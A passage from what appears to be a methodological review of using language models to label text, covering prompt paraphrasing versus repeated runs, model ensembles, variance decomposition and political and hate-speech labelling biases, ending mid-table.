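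Lail and Markham added one sentence to the instruction, saying what to look for in each type of request, such as valid reasoning in mathematics. Combined with eight runs, this raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by a further 2.1 points, to 83.6 per cent. They did not test paraphrases.

Repeating a prompt is of little use when every run gives the same answer. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) tested four models with a prompt from the education organisation Khan Academy that scores a conversation on one criterion at a time. Even at temperature 1, repeated runs agreed at a kappa between 0.886 and 0.969, so voting could change very few scores. Different phrasings might produce disagreement on such a task where repeated runs do not, but the experiment did not test any.

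#### Specialised prompts for checking proofs

The best evidence that varying a prompt's wording can work better than repeating the same prompt comes from mathematics. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether proofs of olympiad-level problems were correct, then compared the models' verdicts with those of human graders. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected.

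One ensemble for grading proofs uses 12 calls per proof. A general grading prompt runs five times, and seven specialised prompts run once each. One of the specialised prompts checks whether the proof meets the conditions of every theorem it uses, and another compares what the proof establishes with what the problem requires. The proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it.

Naik and colleagues report gains of up to 9.1 points in balanced accuracy over the best of three ordinary prompts. Their most striking example is a slightly larger gain of 9.7 points, from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent, for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, on one of the three datasets. The share of proofs on which three separate runs gave the same verdict rose from 76.8 to 92.0 per cent.

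These results compare 12 calls with one, but a further test on two models used equal numbers of calls. Naik and colleagues ran the best single prompt 12 times and chose its voting threshold after seeing the results, which favours the repeated prompt. The ensemble of varied prompts was still more accurate and more consistent, although the paper reports the margin only in a chart without figures. Naik and colleagues also merged all the instructions into one long prompt, which did no better than an ordinary prompt, so the gain depended on making separate calls.

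Varied prompts can give steadier verdicts for a statistical reason. In the example below, which uses invented probabilities, a proof gets 9 acceptances out of 12 on average.

| Calls | Chance of at least 8 acceptances | Chance that two full rounds give the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt run 12 times, accepting with probability 0.75 | 84% | 73% |
| Eight prompts accepting with probability 0.95, four with probability 0.35 | 92% | 85% |

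Both ensembles have the same rate of accepting the proof per call. In the second, each prompt's verdict is more predictable, so the total number of acceptances varies less from round to round, even though the prompts often give opposite verdicts.

Greater accuracy also requires prompts that detect different errors. Naik and colleagues had Claude Code, a coding agent, write and revise such prompts using 200 human-graded proofs, 140 of them flawed. The first search produced 12 prompts that together identified the error in 137 of the flawed proofs, while the strictest prompt alone identified it in 108. But these prompts were too strict to use unchanged, and some rejected up to 37 per cent of correct proofs. A second search therefore adjusted the prompts and the threshold together, and the researchers chose the final version using 400 more proofs.

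Because the prompts were tuned, the improvement is hard to attribute to varied phrasing alone. The specialised prompts differ in their instructions, not only their wording, and the search kept those that worked well together. Five paraphrases of "Is this proof correct?" would have neither advantage. However, the search used only GPT-OSS-120B and 200 proofs from one dataset, and the ensemble still helped the other open models and worked on all three datasets, so it was not merely fitted to one model or dataset.

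#### Varied strategies for solving problems

In Nitarach's competition experiment, mixing four problem-solving strategies gave no clear gain over eight attempts with the usual prompt. That experiment differs in several ways. The alternative strategies were somewhat weaker than the usual prompt and had not been selected by a search to complement it. Each attempt also ran at temperature 1 and involved a long chain of reasoning with access to a programming tool, so repeated attempts with one prompt could already approach the problem in quite different ways.

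Nitarach lowered the temperature to 0.5, which should make repeats of the same prompt more alike and leave more room for variety to help. An equal mix of the four strategies solved 36 of the 50 problems, compared with 38 for the usual prompt. Each figure comes from a single run, and 21 runs of the standard setup had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems. The result is evidence against a large benefit from variety, but the test could easily miss a small one.

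The explanation that Nitarach offers is that repeated attempts already have uncorrelated or negatively correlated errors, so variety has nothing left to reduce. The calculation behind this claim does not support it. For a problem with v correct attempts out of N, it sets p = v/N and estimates the correlation as

[v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)].

Replacing v with pN turns the numerator into −p(1 − p)/(N − 1), so the expression equals −1/(N − 1) whatever the attempts produced. Eight attempts always give −0.14 and three always give −0.5, which are the values Nitarach reports. A meaningful estimate would compare attempts across problems, including those on which all attempts succeeded or all failed. This calculation leaves those problems out, although they are the clearest cases of shared success and shared error.

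*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* reports a more favourable result. Varied instructions beat the best result from repeating the plain prompt by 2.6 per cent, even when the repeats were sampled at a high temperature. However, that comparison counts a problem as solved if any one of 100 answers is right. This measure makes sense when a program can pick out the correct answer, as with code that has to pass a test. It is useless for a yes/no label, because a model that produced each label at least once would always be counted as correct.

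#### Whether different prompts make different errors

Prompts that look different may still fail on the same items. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had five open models judge which of two responses was better. They used two styles of prompt, one for comparing the responses directly and one for rating each response first. On pairs from RewardBench 2, errors were as strongly correlated between judges with different prompt styles as between judges with the same style. The difference in correlation was 0.000, with a margin of error of 0.014.

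Most of those pairs of judges also used different models, so the effect of the prompt is easier to isolate in pairs that used one model with both prompt styles. Hossain and colleagues compared judges from the same model family with judges from different families. Each family supplied only one model to their main panel, so every pair within a family was one model with two prompt styles. On RewardBench 2, the error correlation was 0.08 lower for these pairs than for pairs of different models. On a second dataset, it was 0.19 higher. The benefit of changing the prompt evidently depends on the task, and a researcher needs human labels to measure it.

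With such labels, a researcher could compare paraphrases and repeats directly by running five phrasings five times each on the same texts at the same temperature. Five runs of one phrasing would form a repeated ensemble, and one run of each phrasing would form a mixed ensemble, so both would use five calls per text. The repeated ensemble's results should be averaged over all five phrasings, so that the comparison doesn't depend on one unusually good phrasing. If the mixed ensembles matched the human labels more often, the improvement would be due to the different wordings. None of these experiments made that comparison with paraphrases.

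## Studies that divide the error among phrasings, models and texts

A researcher with a limited number of calls can use them to test more phrasings, more models or more texts. The best choice depends on how much of the variation comes from each, which a crossed design can measure. In a crossed design, every model labels every text under every phrasing, so no phrasing can look different just because it received harder texts.

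### Estimating each source of variation

Suppose one model scores three posts for hostility under three phrasings. The scores are invented.

| | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 | Phrasing 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 19 | 19 | 22 | 20 |
| Post 2 | 46 | 52 | 52 | 50 |
| Post 3 | 76 | 79 | 85 | 80 |
| Average | 47 | 50 | 53 | 50 |

The phrasing averages of 47, 50 and 53 have a variance of 9, but part of that is due to chance. If each phrasing shifted every post by the same amount, post 1 would score 17, 20 and 23. The actual scores depart from this pattern, and the departures across the whole table have a variance of 4.5. Each phrasing average covers three posts, so the departures alone would produce a variance of about 4.5/3 = 1.5 between the averages. Subtracting this leaves 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 for the general effect of wording. *CyclicJudge* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction to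 measure differences between judges.

The departures could come from an interaction between text and phrasing, where a rewording raises the scores of some posts and lowers those of others, or from noise between runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a design with one run per combination cannot separate these two causes, and uses three runs per combination.

This method, called generalizability theory, comes from educational testing, where it separates differences between pupils from differences between examiners. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapts it to language models under the name "total evaluation error". The framework predicts how precise an average over a whole dataset will be. Without the terms for temperature and repeated runs, its equation for N texts, V phrasings and M models is

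variance of the average = σ²(text)/N + σ²(phrasing)/V + σ²(model)/M + σ²(text × phrasing)/(NV) + σ²(text × model)/(NM) + σ²(phrasing × model)/(VM) + σ²(rest)/(NVM).

Variation from each source shrinks only when the researcher averages over more of that source, so adding texts does not reduce the phrasing, model or phrasing-by-model terms. The equation does not use human labels, so its estimate of uncertainty leaves out any error that every phrasing and model shares.

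### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a pilot study of hostility scores gives these variances: 400 for texts, 1 for phrasings, 25 for models, 60 for text by phrasing, 60 for text by model, 2 for phrasing by model and 52 for the rest. The researcher can afford 3,000 calls and wants the average hostility of a large collection. With 600 texts, five phrasings and one model, the variance is

400/600 + 1/5 + 25 + 60/3,000 + 60/600 + 2/5 + 52/3,000 = 26.4.

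The standard error, which is the square root, is 5.1 points. The table compares this with other ways to spend the same 3,000 calls.

| Texts | Phrasings | Models | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 28.2 | 5.3 |
| 600 | 5 | 1 | 26.4 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 10.5 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 5 | 3 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| 250 | 2 | 6 | 6.6 | 2.6 |

With one phrasing and one model, 28 of the 28.2 units would remain however many texts the researcher added. Adding models helps most here because the largest differences are between models. With three models, going from one phrasing to five makes the result slightly worse, because having fewer texts adds more error than the extra phrasings remove. If the researcher labelled every post in the collection, the first term would disappear because the texts would not be a sample.

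### Safety labels, exam questions and human votes

Messing's first application uses AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots give unsafe replies. Three judges labelled 141 replies as safe or unsafe under five phrasings. Choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance of the average, differences between replies for 20.8 per cent and the reply-by-judge interaction for 16.7 per cent. Phrasing alone accounted for less than 0.5 per cent, but the phrasing-by-judge interaction accounted for 12.4 per cent. Rewording the prompt therefore had little effect common to all three judges, but it shifted individual judges' labels in different directions.

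These percentages apply after averaging, so they understate how much wording matters to someone using a single judge. If they refer to the full design, the judge term has been divided by three and the phrasing-by-judge term by fifteen. Multiplying back gives 3 × 43.8 = 131 for judges and 15 × 12.4 = 186 for phrasing by judge, so the interaction would be the largest source of variation with one judge and one phrasing. This reading fits Messing's projection that going from one phrasing and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent. The full design would cost more than thirteen times as much as the three-by-three design and reduce the standard error by only another 5 per cent.

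Messing next tested three models on 200 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with an answer key, so no judge was needed. Each model saw the questions under four phrasings of the prompt. Differences between questions made up about 80 per cent of the variance, while all the terms involving phrasing together made up only 2.7 per cent. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across the phrasings. Messing excluded a fifth phrasing for breaking the answer format. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Keeping it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised phrasing's share of the variance to 70 per cent.

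Messing then compared ways of using a fixed number of model calls on MMLU. Asking each question three times in the same words gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the framework's recommended allocation, which used new questions first and new phrasings once the questions ran out. Asking each question once worked well until the questions ran out, after which a single phrasing allowed no further improvement. At the larger call budgets, adding phrasings roughly halved the remaining error.

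The third application is Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. Three judges assessed 4,676 of these matches under five phrasings. When the judges rated replies from 1 to 5, averaging over judges and phrasings raised agreement with the human vote from 67.0 to 72.5 per cent. When they picked a winner directly, agreement rose only from 68.3 to 69.6 per cent. The larger gain may come partly from the finer scale that averaging creates, as it did when Lail and Markham averaged repeated ratings. Because the averaging combines judges and phrasings, these results do not show how much the phrasings contributed.

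Another simulation on the same matches separates the effects of phrasings and judges. Developers can exploit a noisy ranking by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Messing estimates that a developer who submits 27 versions would gain an average of 56 points on the Elo rating scale when one judge uses one phrasing. Averaging five phrasings with one judge cuts the gain to 46 points, as does averaging three judges with one phrasing. Doing both cuts it to 32. In this simulation, extra phrasings could therefore substitute for extra judges, although more of them were needed.

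Arena also shows why an ordinary confidence interval can become less likely to contain the right value as the sample grows. Suppose one combination of judge and phrasing gives a result 3 percentage points too high. With 100 matches, an ordinary 95 per cent interval around a share of 40 per cent extends almost 10 points each way and will usually include the right value, but with 2,000 matches it extends only about 2 points and will usually miss it. In Messing's simulation with 2,000 matches, ordinary intervals from a single combination contained the true value only 78 per cent of the time, while intervals that allowed for differences between judges and phrasings contained it at least 95 per cent of the time. Messing used the average over all fifteen combinations as the true value, so the simulation tested reliability, not agreement with people.

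### Differences between models and errors they share

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) held the prompt fixed and varied only the model. Seven models scored 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34.4 per cent of the variance came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, 33.4 per cent from some models scoring higher than others overall, and 32.2 per cent from models reacting differently to particular transcripts. The transcript share was 74 per cent for sentiment. It was only 4 per cent for a measure that asked models to count specific words and divide by the length of the text, so models evidently may not apply even an explicit rule in the same way.

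The average of seven models ranks texts more reliably than it measures their levels. A model that scores every transcript ten points too high does not change the ranking, so only the last component counts as error. With the average shares, the reliability of a ranking is 34.4/(34.4 + 32.2/7) = 0.88. For levels, the differences between models also count as error, and reliability is 34.4/(34.4 + 65.6/7) = 0.79. Boustanifar and Mansouri set 0.80 as the standard, and their seven-model average met it for ten of the 13 rankings but only five of the 13 levels.

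These analyses divide up the variation in scores, so they miss any error that the scores share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, instead measured error against an outside standard and divided that up. They had 16 models rate mathematics lessons from transcripts, using several styles of prompt, and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15 per cent of the error. Much of the rest was common to the models. Measures of a teacher's effect on learning are imprecise, so some of it must also be noise in the standard, which no choice of model or prompt could remove.

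### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli's panel of nine models from seven families provides the clearest measurement of shared error between models. For most tasks, the reference label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. On the main task, deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. On every task, the best single model did about as well as the panel or better.

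| Task | Majority of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between two sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| More plausible of two explanations | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two chatbot responses | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Without human labels, a researcher can't tell which model is best, so the panel could still be the safer choice. The panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, so its low value does not seem to be due only to the many sentences Kohli deliberately included on which people disagreed.

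Kohli simulated a panel of judges with the same individual error rates as the real judges but independent errors. The simulated panel was about 94 per cent accurate on MNLI, 22 points above the real panel. Better voting rules closed little of this gap. Weighting models by accuracy raised the real panel's accuracy to only 72.2 per cent, and Dawid–Skene lowered it to 70.7. Across all four tasks, the methods that worked consistently closed at most 11 per cent of the gap. A method that used the correlations between models closed 21 per cent on one task but did worse than a simple majority on another.

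All these figures measure correlation between models, not between phrasings. Kohli reran the panel with a reworded prompt and with the labels in reverse order, and it was still worth 2.15 to 2.17 votes. This shows that the models share errors whatever the wording, but not whether one model makes the same errors under different wordings.

More accurate models can share even more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues tested three models from 2026, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right on 91 to 93 per cent of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker models raised this number but did not necessarily improve accuracy. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes and got 91.5 per cent of pairs right, compared with 93.3 per cent for the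 three strong models alone.

#### Different prompts for one model

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the correlation between phrasings. Seven models used three prompts each to check whether 12,726 product descriptions supported a stated fact, contradicted it or left it open. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between prompts given to the same model and 0.34 between different models. By the formula for effective votes, three prompts for one model count as 1.5 independent votes, and three models count as 1.8.

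| Votes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 88.0% |
| One model, three prompts | 89.9% |
| Three models, one prompt | 91.8% |
| Seven models, one prompt | 93.2% |
| Seven models, three prompts | 95.2% |

Using three prompts helped, but using three models helped about twice as much for the same number of calls. The prompts differed in more than wording. One gave direct instructions, another added examples, and the third assigned the model a role with detailed guidelines. Paraphrases would probably produce more similar errors, so 0.53 may be too low for them.

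The reference labels also depended partly on the panel. When the panel's majority agreed with the data-generating program's target label, Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without human review. This happened for 89 per cent of products. An expert checked 400 of these and rejected the label in 12 cases. Any mistake shared by the panel and the program would count as a correct answer, which hides some shared error.

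None of these studies measured the correlation between the errors one model makes on strict paraphrases. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.906 between repeats of one prompt on numerical estimates, compared with 0.591 between different models. Thirty repeats were equivalent to only 1.1 independent votes. The correlation for paraphrases of a classification prompt should fall between the values for repeats and for substantially different prompts, but these figures cannot determine it exactly because they come from different tasks.

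### Disagreement as a warning sign

Researchers can also use an ensemble's disagreement on each text to decide which texts people should check. Rajamohan, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble based approach to quantifying uncertainty of LLM based classifications*, tested this on 179 questions to an accounting system. The model had to choose the right data source for each question, and a vote over 15 wordings decided the answer. The wordings varied the question rather than the instruction, but the idea is the same.

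The vote was wrong on about 13 questions. The winning answer had less than 70 per cent of the votes in 12 of these, compared with only 19 of the 166 questions the vote got right. Checking every answer below 70 per cent would have meant reading 31 questions to find 12 errors. That is a good result, but it is based on very few errors, and a threshold chosen on the same questions will look better than it would on new ones.

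Disagreement between repeats of one prompt is a weaker signal. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how often a signal ranks a wrong diagnosis as less certain than a right one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. On published case reports, the consistency of repeated answers scored 58 per cent, and the probability the model gave its answer scored 76 per cent. They ran the models at a temperature of 0.2, so repeats had little room to differ. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), two runs of the same judge gave identical scores, which makes their reliability 1.000 even if the judge is useless. Asking models how confident they are may not help either, as Boustanifar and Mansouri found no closer agreement between models when both reported high confidence.

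Disagreement sometimes indicates that a text is hard for both models and people to classify. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* ran 64 prompts on each model and found that the labels generally disagreed more on texts that also divided human coders. Another coder may not settle the label of such a text, because the codebook could be the problem.

#### Why unanimity proves less than it seems to

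Suppose there are two labels and each of five phrasings produces the correct one on 80 per cent of texts. If their errors were independent, all five would be right on 33 per cent of texts and all five wrong on 0.03 per cent, so a unanimous label would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that the model mislabels the same 10 per cent of texts under every phrasing, and that its errors on the other texts are independent across phrasings. For each phrasing to remain 80 per cent accurate overall, it must be right on 89 per cent of the other texts. All five phrasings are then right on 50 per cent of all texts and all five are wrong on 10 per cent, so a unanimous label is right 50/60 = 83 per cent of the time, barely more often than a single phrasing. Split votes are more reliable in this example, with the majority right 97 per cent of the time, because they occur only on the other texts.

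In Kohli's main test, the panel was right on 90.9 per cent of the 319 items where all nine models agreed, and on 63.1 per cent of the other 681. Disagreement was therefore a useful sign of error. But if the models had made their errors independently, the panel would have been wrong on only about 0.02 per cent of the unanimous items, instead of 9.1 per cent. Checking every item on which the models disagreed would have caught about nine in ten of the panel's errors, but would have meant reading two thirds of the collection.

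Scarinci and colleagues report better results. The majority label was right for 65 per cent of products when fewer than half of the 21 votes supported it, and for 99 per cent when more than 85 per cent did. The way they chose the reference labels inflates the second figure. Their expert found no errors in a separate check of 100 unanimous labels, but a sample of that size cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 3 per cent. Hardy and Kim found the opposite for their lesson ratings, which matched pupils' learning less well when the ensemble was restricted to unanimous judgements.

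### Why wording ranks low in some studies and high in others

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each study is trying to measure. In the budget example, going from one phrasing to five reduced the variance of the dataset average only from 28.2 to 26.4. The gain is far larger for a researcher who wants the score of one particular post. The text-by-phrasing term is then no longer divided among hundreds of posts, and the error variance with one phrasing and one model is

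1 + 25 + 60 + 60 + 2 + 52 = 200.

Five phrasings reduce it to 25 + 60 + (1 + 60 + 2 + 52)/5 = 108. Both calculations assume the same model and the same sensitivity to wording. When a rewording raises the scores of some posts and lowers those of others, the changes largely cancel out in the dataset average, but each post keeps its own error. This helps to explain why Messing ranks phrasing alone so low on safety labels, while Subasic and colleagues, who looked at individual judgements, found that rewording alone sharply reduced agreement.

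*Brittlebench* (2026) also looks at individual answers. According to Messing, it attributes nearly half of the variance in performance to changes in the prompt that preserve its meaning. Its analysis does not separate the general effect of a change from its effect on a particular question, so the prompt share includes the interaction between change and question, which Messing's equation divides by the number of texts. *Brittlebench* treats the share as an upper limit. Camuffo and colleagues studied a single comparison between two companies' plans, so the effects of wording could not cancel out across items. Restructuring the clauses of the prompt moved the answers by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other wordings, while replacing words with synonyms moved them by only about 3.

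When a study compares groups, the important error term is the interaction between the group and the judge or phrasing. For example, a judge might be stricter with one chatbot than with another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that extra test items cannot reduce this error. Extra posts would likewise not reduce the error from a phrasing that made one political side's posts look more hostile, even if the phrasing's average over both sides were correct.

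The studies also use different tasks. Exam questions have definite answers, and a strong model will get most of them right under any clear wording, whereas a safety label often requires judgement. Checking that the phrasings are equivalent can matter even more, as the faulty fifth phrasing on MMLU shows. Studies that keep such prompts will rank wording high among the sources of error.

Noise between runs can also be mistaken for an effect of wording. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* by giving a model identical prompts under different names. With two runs per prompt, the usual calculation gave a wording effect of 0.041, where 0 means no effect. Their correction, which never compares a run with itself, brought the estimate to practically zero (−0.005). In another test, the correction reversed which of two models appeared more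 sensitive to wording. For two of the judge models, differences between runs made up 76 and 88 per cent of all disagreement.

Temperature also affects how large the effect of wording is relative to noise. When Feng and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0 for the model Qwen 3.6, variation between runs almost vanished, but the corrected effect of wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054 because small differences in probability had become different labels. Wording can therefore rank well above noise in a study at temperature 0 and well below it in a study of the same model at temperature 1, and both studies can be correct.

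## Political and hateful text: labels compared with human coding

Political and hateful texts are hard to classify partly because researchers disagree about what the categories mean. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, counted a picket by striking nurses as a protest under its 2021 rules but does not under its 2024 rules. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and notes that research often concentrates on such borderline cases. Human coders label most clear-cut texts as the codebook prescribes and tend to disagree about the rest.

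Coders' politics can affect how they disagree. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) cites evidence that annotators' identities and beliefs influence how they label harmful language. Messing used data in which nine people judged whether answers about state institutions favoured one country over another, such as the United States over China. Their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.38).

Developers train chat models to avoid giving offence, and Kotte suggests that this training may also affect how the models label text. One model might rarely call a post hateful, while another might do so too readily. On political questions, a model might tend towards neutral answers.

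Averaging over phrasings can reduce some distortions in labels but not others. Counterbalancing a loaded phrasing, such as "Does this post spread hatred of immigrants?", with one that leans the other way can offset its bias. If the prompts differ in their definitions, personas or safety reminders, the average may not correspond to any one question. A cue in the text, such as the name of a political party, is present under every phrasing. If the codebook requires human coders to ignore the party, any influence it has on the model's labels is an error shared across phrasings.

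### An audit of three small models

Kotte tested three 7-billion-parameter models on six sets of labelled tweets, at temperature zero. Each model labelled every tweet under four instructions. The plain one asked for a label. The other three added a reminder about safety and fairness, described the model as a "deterministic text-classification function", or asked for brief reasoning first.

One task was to label each tweet author's stance on abortion as against, in favour or none. The table shows the percentage of the 280 tweets labelled "against", with an added average over the four instructions.

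| | Plain | Safety reminder | Classification function | Reasoning first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 27.9 | 25.0 | 28.2 | 29.6 | 27.7 |
| Mistral | 43.9 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 53.9 | 43.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 47.1 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Human coding | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |

All twelve estimates are below the human figure, so averaging cancels almost none of the error. Zephyr's average is 39.8 points too low, compared with 39.6 for the plain instruction alone. Squared bias makes up 93 per cent of the mean squared error across the four instructions for Mistral, whose estimates vary most, and about 99 per cent or more for the other two models. Averaging all three models gives 38.5 per cent, which is worse than using Mistral or Qwen alone.

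A majority vote could not have closed the gap either. Under that rule, a tweet counts as "against" only if at least three of its four labels are "against". Qwen produced 177.8 "against" labels per 100 tweets over the four instructions, so at most 59 of every 100 tweets could have met that threshold. The limits for Mistral and Zephyr are 58 and 37.

Kotte calls this pattern neutrality bias because the models moved tweets from "against" to "none". Caution is a plausible cause, but the effect of the safety reminder is only weak evidence for it. The reminder lowered the estimate by 6.8 points for Mistral and 2.9 for Zephyr, and raised it by 2.2 for Qwen. With 280 tweets, the changes for Zephyr and Qwen amount to only eight and six tweets. Another possible cause is that the prompts have no rule on whether an implied stance counts. A coder might infer opposition from a tweet that mentions only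 the unborn, while a model would answer "none". If so, all four instructions share this gap in the codebook, and adding a rule would help more than adding phrasings.

#### Hate speech

The three models do not all err in the same direction on hate speech. The error rates in the last two columns are for the plain instruction.

| | Labelled hateful, plain instruction | Labelled hateful, average of four | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
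|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 43.0% | 41.8% | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Mistral | 75.2% | 69.5% | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 70.6% | 68.8% | 6.5% | 53.3% |
| Human coding | 43.0% | 43.0% | | |

Zephyr's prevalence under the plain instruction is exactly right, yet it mislabelled more than a quarter of the 500 tweets. It missed 68 hateful ones and flagged 68 harmless ones, so the errors cancelled. They would not cancel in a collection with a different prevalence. If p is the true prevalence, m the share of hateful tweets missed and a the share of harmless tweets flagged, the estimate is

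p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a.

If the true prevalence were 10 per cent and the error rates stayed the same, Zephyr would label 28 per cent of the texts as hateful. Checking prevalence on one sample therefore does little to guard against such errors when the model will label a different collection, or when a researcher wants to compare groups with different amounts of hate.

Combining models helps more here than it did for abortion, because Zephyr flags far fewer tweets than the others. But the three-model average is still 60 per cent, 17 points too high. In a separate task, detecting offensive language, Zephyr missed 72.9 per cent of offensive tweets and flagged only 3.1 per cent of inoffensive ones. A researcher could not have predicted the size of that error from Zephyr's results on hate speech.

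These models are small and old, and Kotte warns that the error rates may not apply to larger ones. The four instructions are not paraphrases of one another, so the audit does not measure the effect of rewording alone. Still, paraphrases would probably have varied less than these instructions, leaving even less error for averaging to remove.

### Changed definitions compared with paraphrases

Changing the definition in a prompt should change the labels, but rewording the same definition should not. Mamaev and colleagues measured both effects on three recent models, using 25 published definitions of six concepts. The models marked each text as included, excluded or impossible to decide from the information given. The researchers compared labels under rival definitions of a concept. As a baseline, which they call the paraphrase floor, they also compared labels under paraphrases of one definition.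 The table gives the average percentage of labels that changed for four of the concepts.

| Concept | Gemma 4 31B: definition / paraphrase | Qwen 3.6 27B: definition / paraphrase | Claude Sonnet 5: definition / paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
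| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |

Changing the definition had the larger effect for every concept and model, which is good evidence that the models use the definition they are given. One text described about a dozen people protesting outside a high school. All three models included it when the definition required at least three participants and excluded it when the definition required at least 50, and their explanations cited the minimum.

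Researchers should choose one definition and paraphrase it, rather than combine rival definitions in one ensemble. Gemma labelled 9.1, 11.4, 29.7, 61.3 and 68.6 per cent of the same texts as protests under five definitions. The average, 36 per cent, is not the prevalence of protest under any of them. Mamaev and colleagues argue that competing definitions can correspond to different quantities, each of them defensible.

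The hate speech labels changed little between definitions, mainly because the models labelled very few texts hateful, at most 3.3 per cent under any definition. Gemma labelled 2 of 600 texts hateful under one definition and 17 under another. A study of how common hate speech is would therefore report a rate more than eight times as high under the second definition, even though few labels changed. Mamaev and colleagues chose the protest texts to include borderline cases but drew the hate speech texts at random, so the table is not evidence that hate speech is the less contested concept.

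The paraphrase floor can include noise between runs. When the researchers reran some of Claude's prompts on assassination, another of the six concepts, 12.2 per cent of the labels changed, about the same as between paraphrases (12.1 per cent). For protest, 5.0 per cent changed between reruns and 12.0 per cent between paraphrases. Claude labelled up to 50 texts per request, and on fake news this batching led it to give every text in some batches the same label. When it labelled one such batch again with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed, so they were in effect a single judgement rather than 50 independent ones.

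### Political personas and errors by target group

Telling a model to adopt a political persona is a more drastic change, and it lets researchers test whether a model's apparent politics affect its labels. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested this with eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They began with the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, each from −10 to +10.

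Each model's score averages its answers over 300 prompt configurations, which varied the language, the instruction, the order of the options and other features. This averaging removes some artefacts completely. A model that always picked the first option would score +4.36 towards the authoritarian end in the standard order, but zero once the reversed orders are included. The larger models still scored on the economic left and the libertarian side of the social axis.

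The context added to some prompts also had large effects. One version told the model to accept the statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote out an answer first, this instruction raised agreement with a statement of racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on a four-step scale, and with a statement about astrology by 1.20 steps. It therefore seems to have made the models more agreeable in general. These were the largest changes the researchers found, so they don't represent the typical effect.

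Debevc and colleagues then had the models classify 13,320 texts about ten groups of people. Humans had labeled exactly half of the texts about each group as hateful. Personas that had moved the larger models across most of the political compass changed these labels much less. Varying the political role, persona wording or added context gave the average probability of "hateful" over all the texts a standard deviation of between 0.02 and 0.14. The researchers consider this modest next to the models' uncertainty about individual texts, which ranged from 0.20 to 0.37. But uncertainty about individual texts largely averages out in a prevalence estimate, while a shift of 0.10 due to the persona could change the estimate by about ten percentage points.

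On a second task, judging the sentiment of debate topics, the models' labels agreed most closely with the reference labels when the models had no persona or a centrist one. The test had only 30 topics, so each topic accounted for more than three percentage points of agreement.

#### A false difference between groups

The hate speech results without a persona each combine 30 prompt configurations, with varied instructions and contexts, so they show the errors that remain after averaging over wording. The researchers report precision (the share of flagged texts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful texts that are flagged). Half the texts are hateful, so the share flagged is half the recall divided by the precision. With recall of 0.80 and precision of 0.56, Gemma 3 27B flags 0.5 × 0.80/0.56 = 71 per cent of texts about Black people.

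| | Texts about Asian people flagged | Texts about Black people flagged |
|---|---|---|
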